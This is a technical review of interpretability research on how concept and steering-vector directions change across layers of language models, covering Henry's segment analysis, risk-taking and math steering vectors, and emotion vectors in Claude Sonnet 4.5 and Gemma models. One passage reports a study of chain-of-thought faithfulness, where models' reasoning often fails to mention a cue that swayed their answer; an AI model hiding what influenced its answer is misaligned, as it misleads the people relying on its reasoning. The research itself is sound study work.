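The concepts include negation, plurality, sentiment, formality, sarcasm, deception and exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data). Each has 250 pairs of passages, except exfiltration, which has 249. Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the passages, which are 150–350 tokens long. The two passages in a pair share a topic and a register and should differ only in the concept. Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label. He then ran the passages through base models (models without instruction tuning) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. At every layer, he recorded the activations at the last token and took the difference between the means of the two sides of the pairs.

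The pairs don't always isolate the intended concept. Human raters checked 180 of them and found 119 clean. None of the ten pairs they checked for moral valence passed, because the negative passages were morally bad when they should have been neutral. The direction for that concept therefore runs from bad to good rather than from "no moral content" to "moral content". Causation and deception have a milder form of the same problem. The pairs for these concepts still produce stable directions, so they can be used to study how a direction changes with depth, as long as the labels aren't treated as exact descriptions.

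### Cutting a model's depth into segments

To find where a concept forms, Henry scores how far apart the two classes of text are at each layer l:

S(l) = ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖ / √(½(tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace, tr Σ, is the average squared distance of a text from its class mean, so S(l) is the distance between the two means divided by the typical distance of a text from its own mean. If the means are 6 apart and texts typically lie 5 from their own mean, S(l) is 1.2.

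The score counts spread in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the class means are 1 apart along one axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along 4,095 other axes. A classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly, yet S(l) would be only 0.016. A dip in the curve may therefore come from an increase in the stream's overall spread, even if the concept is just as easy to detect.

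Henry cuts the curve at its saddle points, the lowest points between neighbouring peaks. Suppose S(l) in a model with layers 0–23 peaks at layers 6 and 17, and the lowest point between them is at layer 11. The segments are then layers 0–11 and 12–23. Every layer always belongs to exactly one segment, so calling a segment a "zone" doesn't imply that the concept forms only there.

The number of segments depends on the detector's settings. A peak has to stand out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and the detector merges two segments if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. Henry hasn't checked these software defaults against independent evidence of where concepts form, or tested how other values change the results. With these settings, a concept has 2.21 segments per model on average, each about twelve layers long.

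### How much the directions change

The entry-exit cosine is the absolute value of the cosine between the concept directions at a segment's first and last layers. Henry averages it over each concept's segments in each model, which gives 493 values with a mean of 0.285 and a median of 0.292. Of these values, 91.5% are below 0.5, and 15.4% are below 0.1, where the directions are close to perpendicular. The averages for individual models range from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B and don't consistently rise or fall with model size.

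Estimation noise is unlikely to explain most of this, but the comparison with the noise floor doesn't settle the question, because Henry measured the floor at the layer where separation peaks and the estimates are most reliable. The floor of 0.970 is an average over seven models, which ranged from 0.966 to 0.975. The entry-exit cosine uses the ends of the segment, which are low points of the separation curve unless they are the model's first or last layer. Henry acknowledges this problem for the entry layer, but it also applies to many exit layers.

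Suppose that the direction doesn't change and that the exit estimate is as reliable as one at the peak. By the reliability formula in the previous section, noise would lower the entry-exit cosine to 0.285 only if two independent sets of 250 pairs gave entry directions with a cosine of about 0.08. Henry used the same texts at every layer, which tends to raise the entry-exit cosine, so the entry estimate would have to be even less reliable. This could happen where a concept is barely present at the last token in the first layer or two. The low cosine would then reflect the concept's first appearance rather than a change from an earlier direction.

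A bigger problem is that the entry-exit cosine tends to be lower for longer segments (the correlation is −0.53), so short segments show less change. Henry notes that different detector settings would change the average even if the models stayed the same. Pooling all 1,091 segments, which gives more weight to concepts with many short ones, also raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342.

Steady drift can produce a cosine this low without any special process of concept formation. Suppose the cosine between adjacent layers is always 0.89, about what Gangloff found, and each step adds a component orthogonal to all earlier directions. After n steps, the cosine with the starting direction is 0.89ⁿ. A twelve-layer segment has eleven steps, which gives 0.28.

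The actual drift is less even, though. Henry reports that the largest change in a single layer averages 0.380 (one minus the cosine), which means a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring layers. This figure hardly depends on segment length (r = −0.07), so it is better evidence than the entry-exit cosine that directions sometimes turn sharply. However, another analysis in Henry's series found no reliable link between the sharp turns and the saddle points. The segments may describe how separation rises and falls without marking distinct stages in how the direction moves.

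Taking the absolute value hides sign reversals between layers, which matter for steering but not for ablation. Henry ignores the sign on the grounds that it depends only on which class one labels positive, but the labels are the same at every layer, so a change of sign between layers is real.

### Whether the directions settle

Henry calls the direction at a segment's last layer the "settled direction" and the next layer the "handoff layer". The cosine between the directions at those two layers measures how well the settled direction persists into the handoff layer. The last segment has no next layer, so the formula uses the final layer twice and gives exactly 1. This happens in 493 of the 1,091 segments. For the other 598, the mean cosine is 0.828, and 51.7% exceed 0.85.

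A cosine of 0.828 after one layer means the direction is not very stable. If each later layer changed it by as much, each time in a new direction, the cosine would fall to 0.27 within seven layers. By that standard, the direction changes faster at the boundary than in an average segment. Some of the drop may be noise, since the separation curve is at a low point at the boundary. The mean cosine rises with depth, from 0.814 for a concept's first segment to 0.863 for its third, so later directions seem somewhat steadier.

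In the May version, Henry claimed that a settled direction stays stable through the remaining layers. He has withdrawn this claim because he never compared the settled direction with the final layer's direction. Each layer's direction is a separate estimate, so the data can't show that one component turned into another.

These cosines also do not show whether the original component disappears or stays intact while later layers add other components. The length of the difference in means could help tell these cases apart, and it is already the numerator of S(l). Henry has released the activations, so other researchers could check this length without running the models.

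### Ablating the directions

A direction can separate two sets of texts at one layer without affecting anything later. To check for a later effect, Henry ablated the settled direction at the handoff layer and measured the separation of the two classes at the final layer. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, but by only 0.07% when a random direction was ablated. In each of the 472 combinations tested, the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random directions.

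The random baseline is close to the chance level of 1/d, which ranges from 0.02% to 0.195% for these models. The ratio between the two effects therefore grows with the model's width, and Henry no longer treats it as a measure of how precisely a model encodes a concept. The test still shows that removing a random direction does not do the same damage.

The 66.3% is harder to interpret. The average leaves out 21 combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which ablation didn't reduce separation. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, ablating the handoff layers often increased the final separation, and Henry can't explain why. The measure is also partly circular, because ablation removes the difference between the class means at the chosen layer, and S(l) measures the length of that same difference. The result is informative only to the extent that later layers could have restored the difference, which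 they have little chance to do when ablation happens near the end of the model.

Separation can also fall without a loss of information. In Gemma-2-2B, a classifier trying to tell the two classes apart scored about 0.95 both before and after the ablation, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2, the same operation lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. The differences between paired texts were spread over an effective 20–78 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3–14 in other models. Removing a concept from Gemma-2-2B would therefore require a subspace of many dimensions.

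That spread also makes the average difference harder to estimate. The noise floor for Gemma-2-2B was only 0.760, and Henry projects that the model would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to produce equally stable directions. His May paper presented the Gemma results as a sign of unusually precise encoding, but he now considers them uninformative.

None of these figures measures the models' output. A small pilot did measure next-token predictions. Ablating a concept direction had a specific effect in 27 of 28 models, but ablating at the separation peak worked no better than at a matched control layer.

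### Is the handoff layer special?

Henry next compared removing each segment's settled direction at its handoff layer with removing the direction at the segment's separation peak. Both methods ablate one layer per segment. Ablating at the handoff layers reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 concept-model combinations (69.2%), and for a majority of concepts in 21 of the 29 models.

But the handoff layer is almost always deeper than the peak, and a deeper ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. As a control, Henry therefore paired each handoff layer with another layer as close as possible to the same depth and ablated the direction found there. The handoff layers did better than their controls in only 263 of 493 combinations (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456).

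The May version reported that the handoff layers beat a depth-matched control by 32.5 percentage points. The control ablated only one layer, matched to the shallowest handoff layer, while the handoff condition ablated one in every segment. When Henry repeated this unequal comparison on the current data, the handoff layers won 94.5% of the time. Almost all of the apparent advantage came from ablating more and deeper layers.

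The corrected control shows that nothing sets the handoff layer apart from the layers next to it, but it doesn't prove that settling is irrelevant. The closest layer in depth is usually a neighbour of the handoff layer, where the concept direction is likely to be similar. If both directions have already settled, or neither has, we should expect a tie. A better test would compare layers at the same depth whose directions are changing at very different rates, for example by using different concepts in the same model.

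Other results point the same way:

- When Henry split the pairs in half and located the handoff layer separately in each half, the two agreed only 55.2% of the time. Choosing the layer from one half and testing it on the other nevertheless preserved the advantage over the peak (83.6%, against 84.3% without the split).
- In six models, he used the directions to classify held-out texts. The scores at the handoff layer and the peak differed by less than 0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero.
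- In 13 models, he compared the handoff layers with layers picked at random. The handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 combinations, but random layers are shallower on average, so this may be another effect of depth. In three models, including two from the Qwen family, the handoff layers lost more often than they won.

### Several segments for one concept

Of the 493 combinations, 113 have a single segment, 225 have two, and 155 have three or more. For concepts with a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between the directions at the two peaks was only 0.12–0.41, depending on the concept. A direction from one peak is therefore a poor geometric substitute for one from the other, whether the model has two distinct representations of the concept or a single representation that changes gradually.

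To test whether the segments depend on each other, Henry ablated every combination of handoff layers in the 42 cases with several segments in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. In 37 of the 42, ablating only the shallower handoff layers reduced the separation at the deepest one. The average reductions in the three models were 25%, 15% and 40%, respectively. Later layers therefore seem to compute part of their version of a concept from the earlier version, which could make an early edit work despite a low cosine. But most of the later separation remained, so an early edit alone would be incomplete.

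The deepest segment was the best single place to ablate in 40 of the 42 cases. This may again be an effect of depth, because Henry measured the result at the final layer and didn't run a depth-matched control for this experiment. Even there, ablation never came close to removing all of the separation.

Ablating every segment at once didn't reliably reduce separation more than the best single ablation. It did so in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 26 cases in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, where it did worse on average. One possible reason is that Henry estimated all the directions in the unmodified model. Once an early ablation has changed the stream, the direction stored for a later layer may no longer match the concept there. Re-estimating each direction after the earlier ablations would test this explanation, but Henry hasn't yet done so.

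These results favour a late layer for reducing separation at the output when only one layer can be chosen. They don't support a more precise rule, and they don't necessarily apply to steering. Henry mentions a pilot on sentiment in one model where a single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep segment, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect of any method tried. The pilot didn't confirm that the steered text was still coherent.

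### How far to trust the series

When Henry announced the papers in May, in *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, he reported that the advantage of the handoff layer was stronger in models with standard multi-head attention (78.3%) than in models with grouped-query attention (47.1%), where several heads share some of their computations. The difference disappeared when he expanded the corpus from 23 models to 29 and remeasured some of the original models. A majority of concepts then favoured the handoff layer in 13 of 17 multi-head models and 6 of 9 grouped-query models. One small model, Pythia-160M, went from 59% to 29% between the two versions with the same number of text pairs, and Henry can't reconstruct why. He has no estimate of how much a single model's results would vary if he repeated the runs.

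He had also published seven predictions about the zones before running the full analysis, including one that ablation would work best in the middle of a zone. The data from the original seven concepts did not clearly confirm any of the predictions.

Henry reports these failures in detail, which makes the remaining results easier to believe. Still, one person designed the segments, wrote the software and ran the tests, with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. A companion paper gives a similar figure for the handoff comparison (68.8%), but it uses a subset of the same runs, and Henry says the series contains no independent test of the comparison. No outside group seems to have replicated or disputed the work.

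Two other studies independently support the basic observation that concept directions drift. Gangloff and Oskin used different concepts and methods, and each found an average change of a little under 30° per layer. Henry's figure for the step across a segment boundary is about 34° when converted to an angle. Neither of the other studies relied on his segments, so their evidence for drift would stand even if the zones turned out to be wrong.

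## Steering vectors taken from one layer and compared or applied at another

Henry mostly measured how well a direction separates two sets of texts. A steering vector also has to change what the model writes, so we can compare vectors from different layers by their effects on the text as well as by the angles between them. The two comparisons often give different results.

### How quickly the vectors turn

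In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues compared nine ways of building vectors meant to make four chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, take more or fewer risks. Some contrast an instruction to take risks with an instruction to be cautious. Others contrast descriptions of a bold person and a cautious one. Two use only a card game, comparing rounds in which the model predicts it will turn over many cards with rounds in which it predicts it will turn over few.

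Most of the methods compute the difference in means at the last token of the prompt, separately at each layer. Kocielnik and colleagues then add each layer's vector at that same layer, using every second layer across the middle of the model, for example the even-numbered layers from 8 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The absolute cosine between a steering vector and its version two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers it was close to chance. This was true in all four models and every family of methods. Steady drift is enough to explain the pattern, because a cosine that halves every two layers falls to 0.06 after eight, compared with about 0.013 for random directions.

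These risk vectors change direction across layers faster than Gangloff's vectors for mathematical concepts, which still had cosines of 0.58–0.79 at a distance of four layers. A cosine that halved every two layers would fall to 0.25 over that distance. Sampling noise may contribute, since some of the risk vectors come from as few as eight prompts on each side, and a split-half comparison at each layer would show how much. But noise may not be the main cause, because Kocielnik and colleagues used the same prompts at every layer.

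### A vector that changes less

The exception was the persona vector from the first section, whose cosine stayed at 0.4–0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. To build it, Kocielnik and colleagues had the model respond in a bold persona and in a cautious one, and averaged the activations over the response tokens.

The choice of tokens may explain the difference. For most of the other vectors, the activations come from a token that is the same on both sides of the contrast, and only the earlier text differs. The difference at that token is zero before the first layer, so the layers have to produce the whole vector there. But bold and cautious responses contain different words, so their input vectors already differ, and the residual stream carries that difference forward. This would fit Gangloff's finding that concepts were detectable in the input vectors after averaging over all the tokens of a text.

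A simple model shows how a persistent component would produce this pattern. Suppose the vector at each layer is a·p + b·q, where p is a unit vector that stays the same at every layer. Let q be a unit vector perpendicular to p and to the q of every other layer. The cosine between any two layers is then

a² / (a² + b²)

however far apart they are. A cosine of 0.45 would mean that 45% of the squared length lies along p. Under steady drift, the cosine would keep falling towards zero.

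Other explanations are possible. Averaging over 120 responses on each side reduces noise, and a single coordinate with very large values could also act as p. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they could by reading the persona vector at the last prompt token, or by reading the other vectors over generated responses.

Even the persona vector isn't very stable. At a cosine of 0.45, ablating one layer's version at another layer would leave 89% of the other version's length. Its relative stability didn't make it more useful either. Like all the other vectors built from descriptions of a person, it changed the model's choices in two gambling tasks no more than random vectors could. The vectors built from the model's own choices had a larger effect than random vectors in every model and task. Their median effect was 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects,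 although their directions changed across layers about as quickly as the rest. Such rapid change does no harm when each layer receives its own version of the vector.

### Do the relations between vectors persist?

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared vectors from different methods within each layer. Vectors from the same family tended to be similar, while vectors that changed the model's choices were nearly perpendicular to vectors that changed its answers to personality questionnaires. A pair's families explained 60% of the variation in cosine similarity, depth explained only another 4.5%, and the model another 0.6%. They conclude that the relations between vectors stay the same as the frame rotates with depth.

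This is weaker evidence for relational alignment than it seems. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular at every layer, so a cosine that stays near zero is little evidence of what the layers share. The larger cosines are more informative, and they changed. For pairs of vectors built from task instructions, the absolute cosine rose at a rate of 0.72 per full depth of the model, or about 0.36 over half the depth. It rose similarly for pairs of vectors that changed questionnaire answers.

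No single rotation can account for these changes. Within families, the similarities mostly rose until about halfway through the model and then levelled off. Relational alignment reasonably describes the layers after that point, but not the whole range. Gangloff's nearly identical similarity tables are much stronger evidence of relational alignment.

### Averaging cosines and averaging vectors

One can summarise how similar two methods are across a model by computing the cosine between their vectors at each layer and averaging the results, or by averaging each method's vectors over the layers and computing a single cosine. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, the first procedure gave values roughly eight times as high. They attribute this to each vector turning with depth, so that averaging over layers combines nearly perpendicular vectors and loses the relationship between the methods.

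Turning alone can't do this. Let uₗ and vₗ be the two methods' unit vectors at layer l, with a cosine of 0.5 at each of L layers. Suppose that both turn so much that every vector at one layer is perpendicular to every vector at the other layers. The average of the u vectors then has length 1/√L, and so does the average of the v vectors. Their dot product is

(1/L²) · (L · 0.5) = 0.5/L

Dividing by the product of the lengths, 1/L, gives a cosine of 0.5. Averaging shortens both vectors but preserves the angle between them.

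Something else must therefore contribute to the eightfold gap. The cosines may change sign between layers, which averaging absolute values would hide. With a cosine of +0.5 at five layers and −0.5 at four, the averaged vectors have a cosine of only 0.056. But the signs would have to cancel almost perfectly to produce a gap this large, since random signs over eight or nine layers would typically produce a gap of about 3.5-fold.

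Small overlaps between different layers could also explain the gap. If the u vector at each of eight layers had a cosine of −0.0625 with each v vector at the other seven, the cosine between the average u and average v would fall from 0.5 to 0.0625. Independent noise wouldn't have this effect on unrelated vectors, because their averages are as close to perpendicular as the vectors themselves.

The gap could simply come from a missing normalization. Averaging unit vectors and taking the dot product of the averages without dividing by their lengths gives 0.5/L in the toy case. The main set of steering layers contains eight or nine layers, depending on the model, so this would produce a gap of almost exactly the reported size. The description of the calculation doesn't rule this out.

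Averaging the cosines is still the safer choice, because it doesn't mix layers. When used for editing, an averaged vector can also remove little of a layer's vector. In the toy case with eight layers, the averaged vector has a cosine of 0.35 with each layer's vector, so ablating it at any one layer would leave 94% of the length of that layer's vector.

### High cosines between distant layers

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report results that seem incompatible with this decay. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as an appeal to the authority of a Stanford professor. The reasoning a model writes before answering (its chain of thought) only sometimes mentions the cue. For each of four cues, they took the difference in means between responses that mentioned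 it and those that didn't. They used a classifier to choose the layer for each cue, so the four vectors came from different layers. They treat the vectors as comparable because the residual stream is additive and all layers share one space.

In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors were similar:

| Cues compared | Layers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and hidden metadata | 15 and 12 | 0.65 |
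| Hidden metadata and insider tip | 12 and 41 | 0.49 |
| Professor and insider tip | 15 and 41 | 0.82 |

If the similarity between these vectors decayed as fast as it did for most of the risk-taking vectors, it would be too small to measure after 26 layers. The vectors also come from different cues, which should reduce their similarity further. The fourth vector, from layer 7, had cosines between −0.13 and −0.20 with the others.

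An additive stream makes these cosines meaningful but doesn't guarantee that they will be high. They may be high partly because of the type of text used. Nguyen and colleagues built their vectors from generated reasoning, much as Kocielnik and colleagues built the persona vector from generated responses. Reasoning that mentions a cue may contain characteristic words whatever the cue is, and the stream could carry a component tied to those words through many layers.

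A few dominant coordinates could also produce high cosines. This may have happened in Gemma-3 4B, where the vectors for the insider tip and for a fourth cue, a hint about how to exploit the grader, came from layers 15 and 33 and had a cosine of −0.84. It would be odd for a model to represent mentioning one cue and mentioning another in nearly opposite directions. But if one noisy coordinate dominated both vectors, the cosine would be large in magnitude and its sign would be random. The three positive cosines in Gemma-3 12B don't rule this out, because three random signs agree one time in four. Nguyen and colleagues compare their cosines with those of random directions, which have a standard deviation of about 0.02, but that baseline can't detect the problem.

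The two smaller models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B, showed no consistent similarity across cues, but this is weak evidence about the effect of depth. In Gemma-3 4B, even two vectors from neighbouring layers (32 and 33) had a cosine of only 0.05. The estimates may also be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues built a second set of vectors from templated responses. For the professor cue, the two methods gave vectors with a cosine of 0.80 at the same layer in Gemma-3 12B, but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. A low cosine between layers is hard to interpret when two estimates at one layer differ this much.

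The main difference between the two studies is that Kocielnik and colleagues follow one vector from layer to layer, while Nguyen and colleagues compare vectors for different cues at different layers. A better test would compute each cue's vector at every layer and compare pairs of layers, using a separate half of the data for each layer in the pair. It would then repeat the comparison without the largest coordinates.

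### Different vectors with similar effects

Low cosines don't rule out functional alignment. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They froze the model and used reinforcement learning to find a vector that produced more correct answers when added at a single layer. They trained a separate vector for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

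Steering vectors trained at most layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked about equally well. The unmodified model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a single vector at any of layers 0–22 raised this to 35–40%, compared with 43.8% after training the whole model. Since every vector was trained for the same reward, similar scores don't show that the vectors work in the same way. Sinii and colleagues therefore measured how each one changed the activations at later layers.

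Let F_l(x) be the activation at layer l for input x, and let F_l(x; sᵢ) be the activation after adding the vector sᵢ at layer i. The shift that has reached layer l is

ΔF_l,i(x) = F_l(x; sᵢ) − F_l(x)

This shift soon stopped resembling the vectors trained at later layers. The shift from layer 14, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, 0.18 with the one at layer 18, and 0.05 with the one at layer 25.

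At the end of the model, however, the effects converged. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift each vector caused at the final layer over many tokens and compared the averages. For vectors added at layers 0–26, every pair of averages had a cosine of at least 0.75, but the vector trained at the last layer had a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. It acted mainly by raising the probability of certain opening words, and adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of its improvement.

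This is the clearest evidence so far for functional alignment without same-coordinates alignment, but it concerns only the average shift. The shift at a single token had an average cosine with the mean shift of 0.71 for the vector added at layer 14 and 0.41 for the vector added at layer 1. The shared direction therefore accounts for roughly half of the squared length in the first case and a sixth in the second. The remainder varies between tokens and could differ between vectors. A useful control would be to test whether random vectors added at different layers also produce similar average shifts at the end.

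Sinii and colleagues conclude that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. To check this, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance, so the direction matters at those layers. But the check doesn't fully separate the mechanisms, because a shift that arrives from an earlier layer varies from token to token and can carry information that no fixed vector can.

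Nguyen and colleagues also found that nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects. In Gemma-3 12B, they built one vector for the professor cue from reasoning puzzles at layer 3 and another from general-knowledge questions at layer 10. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.04, yet the layer-3 vector also made the model mention the cue more often on the general-knowledge questions. Across all three models and three datasets, a vector's effect depended mostly on the test questions and hardly at all on the questions used to build it.

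The experiments don't include steering with random vectors, so almost any disturbance might have had the same effect. The results for the layer-10 vector make this less likely. On the general-knowledge questions, 29% of responses began to mention the cue and only 3% stopped, whereas an undirected disturbance should produce changes in both directions.

They also report that vectors found by optimisation were nearly perpendicular to differences in means at the same layer but had comparable effects. They measured those angles for the professor cue on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the difference-in-means vector raised the rate of mentions in Gemma-3 12B by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The evidence for comparable effects is stronger on the general-knowledge questions, where the methods produced gains of 24 to 28 points, but they don't report angles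 for those vectors.

When Kocielnik and colleagues narrowed the range of layers they steered, the effect fell slightly less than the number of layers did. For example, keeping 75–78% of the layers preserved 85% of the effect. The effects of steering along nearly perpendicular vectors at different layers therefore seem to add up, although this doesn't show that each layer contributes equally.

Kocielnik and colleagues also removed from the task-instruction vectors any component associated with surface features, such as an instruction to choose a large number. This shortened the vectors by only 5% but removed 59% of their effect on the model's choices. A vector that loses 5% of its length has a cosine of about 0.31 with the part removed, close to the 0.285 that Henry found between early and late directions. Directions with a cosine this low could therefore still share a component that produces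 most of their effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kocielnik and colleagues worked within each layer rather than across layers.

### Moving a vector to another layer

An editor who wants to reuse one vector throughout a model needs it to work when added at layers other than the one it came from, and functional alignment alone does not ensure this.

Contrastive activation addition, introduced in 2023, made the difference in means a standard way to build steering vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues note that early searches over layers found steering to work reliably in the middle of a model. A search that adds each layer's vector at that same layer can locate good layers to steer, but it can't test whether a vector works at a different layer, because it changes the vector and the layer together.

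In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They took their steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. One direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B was especially effective, and it had a comparably strong effect when they added it at earlier layers instead.

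The closest matches to the layer-28 direction in the other layers' dictionaries tended to be less similar to it, and to have weaker steering effects, the farther their layers were from layer 28. The original vector therefore kept its effect across layers better than its closest counterparts did. This makes sense if layer 28 or later layers use that particular direction, since a vector added earlier can persist until then even if the earlier layers don't use it.

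The result covers one direction in one model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect only as comparable. They don't say whether they adjusted the steering strength for each layer. The residual stream usually has a smaller norm at early layers, so a vector of fixed length makes a larger relative change there, which could hide some loss of effectiveness.

Moving a vector to a later layer should be harder, because the components it would have affected may already have run. Sinii and colleagues took the vector trained at the second-to-last layer and added it after the last layer instead. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector scored 36.9% in its original place. After the move, it lost part of its benefit and performed about as well as the vector trained for the last layer, which scored 29.4%. The result in Llama was similar.

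The moved vector thus kept its direct effect on the output but lost the effect it would have had through the last layer. When Sinii and colleagues skipped only the last layer's attention step and let its feed-forward network process the vector, more than half of the benefit remained in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. These tests cover only the end of the model, where few components remain to process the vector, so they don't show how much of its effect a vector from layer 10 would lose at layer 20.

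A single operation between neighbouring layers can make a large difference to how well a steering vector works. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21%, while the one trained at layer 25 reached 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the gap to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, and a vector trained for the position just after that step largely closed it. A late edit can therefore fail because of where it enters the computation, even if the concept's direction has barely changed between layers.

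A controlled test would take the vector from each layer and add it at all the other layers. The steering strength would need to be comparable across layers. Kocielnik and colleagues scale each vector by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, because the raw lengths of their vectors vary more than a hundredfold between layers. The test should compare each moved vector with the receiving layer's own vector and with random vectors at matched strength. If layers align only after a map is applied, a vector transformed by that map should work better than the same vector moved unchanged.

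## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models

Emotions are a convenient test of relational alignment because there are many of them and psychologists have already measured how people relate them to one another. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared vectors for 171 emotions across the layers of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relations between the emotions stayed similar through most of the model. Studies of open models help show where that stability comes from and whether the vectors' directions are equally stable.

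### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all. They then ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream at each layer over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the mean over its 1,200 stories minus the mean over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, so the fear vector describes what distinguishes fear from other emotions.

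Activations along these vectors sometimes depended on features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions in which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to explain 50% of the variance and projected them out of every emotion vector. Their qualitative findings also held without this step.

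The cleaning could still affect a comparison of directions between layers. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure with new stories on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and computed the neutral directions separately at each layer. Cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' variance. If two layers represent an emotion with the same direction but have different neutral directions, cleaning can make their emotion vectors differ. A direct comparison should therefore include the raw vectors.

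### What the cross-layer test compares

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 14 evenly spaced layers from the central portion of the model. At each layer they computed the cosine between every pair of emotions, producing a 171-by-171 table. They then computed the cosine between the tables for each pair of layers, a form of representational similarity analysis. The structure was relatively stable through most of the model, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers.

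This is evidence for relational alignment, but the test can't show that fear has the same direction at two different layers, because every cosine in a table compares two vectors from the same layer. Multiplying every emotion vector at one layer by the same orthogonal matrix preserves the cosines between them, so it would leave that layer's table and the test's score unchanged.

The rotation can be as large as we like. The 171 vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions, and a residual stream with thousands of dimensions is large enough to rotate that span onto a perpendicular one. Every emotion's new direction would then have a cosine of zero with its old one, but the test score would stay the same. Ablating the old directions would remove nothing from the new ones.

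Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern within Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built further vectors from dialogues, one set for the speaker's emotions and one for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, yet the similarities between emotions were highly consistent across the two sets.

The tables of pairwise similarities can match even between models that have no coordinates in common. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared six Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. In all nine planned comparisons, the similarities agreed at above 0.99.

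### How much the words explain

Hollowell's replication covers all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. He compared each layer's table with that of layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model. He also correlated the first two principal components of the emotion vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31's table | Ten nearest neighbours shared with layer 31 | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
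|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors only | 0.882 | – | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

For the first row, Hollowell averaged the input vectors of the words in the stories, without running any layer. The result has a similarity of 0.882 to layer 31, and that similarity barely rises over the first 22 layers. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.960 in the input vectors and 0.987 at layer 31. The stories don't name the emotion (Hollowell checked 300 and found none that did), but stories about similar emotions use similar words. Any layer that preserves information about those words will produce a similar table. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treat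 the structure mainly as a sanity check.

A similarity of 0.88 is therefore more a baseline than a finding. The rise around layers 22–26 is the informative part, and after it the values in the table hardly change for about 15 layers.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It runs a smaller version of the test, with six emotions, on three models that accept both text and images. For vectors from text stories, the similarity was at least 0.89 between every pair of sampled layers. For vectors from images, it was high within certain ranges of layers but lower between different ranges. An image contains no words whose input vectors could supply the structure from the start, so the layers have to build it.

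A high score can also conceal a large change. In Gemma 2 27B, the second component's correlation with arousal rises from about 0.2 to 0.65, while the similarity between the tables only rises from 0.88 to 1. The test gives each component a weight proportional to the square of its variance, and at layer 31 the first component has 27% of the variance and the second 13%. If the vectors have similar lengths, deleting the second component from one layer entirely would still leave a similarity above 0.9. (Arousal isn't necessarily missing from the early layers. Before layer 27 it aligned better with the first or third component than with the second.)

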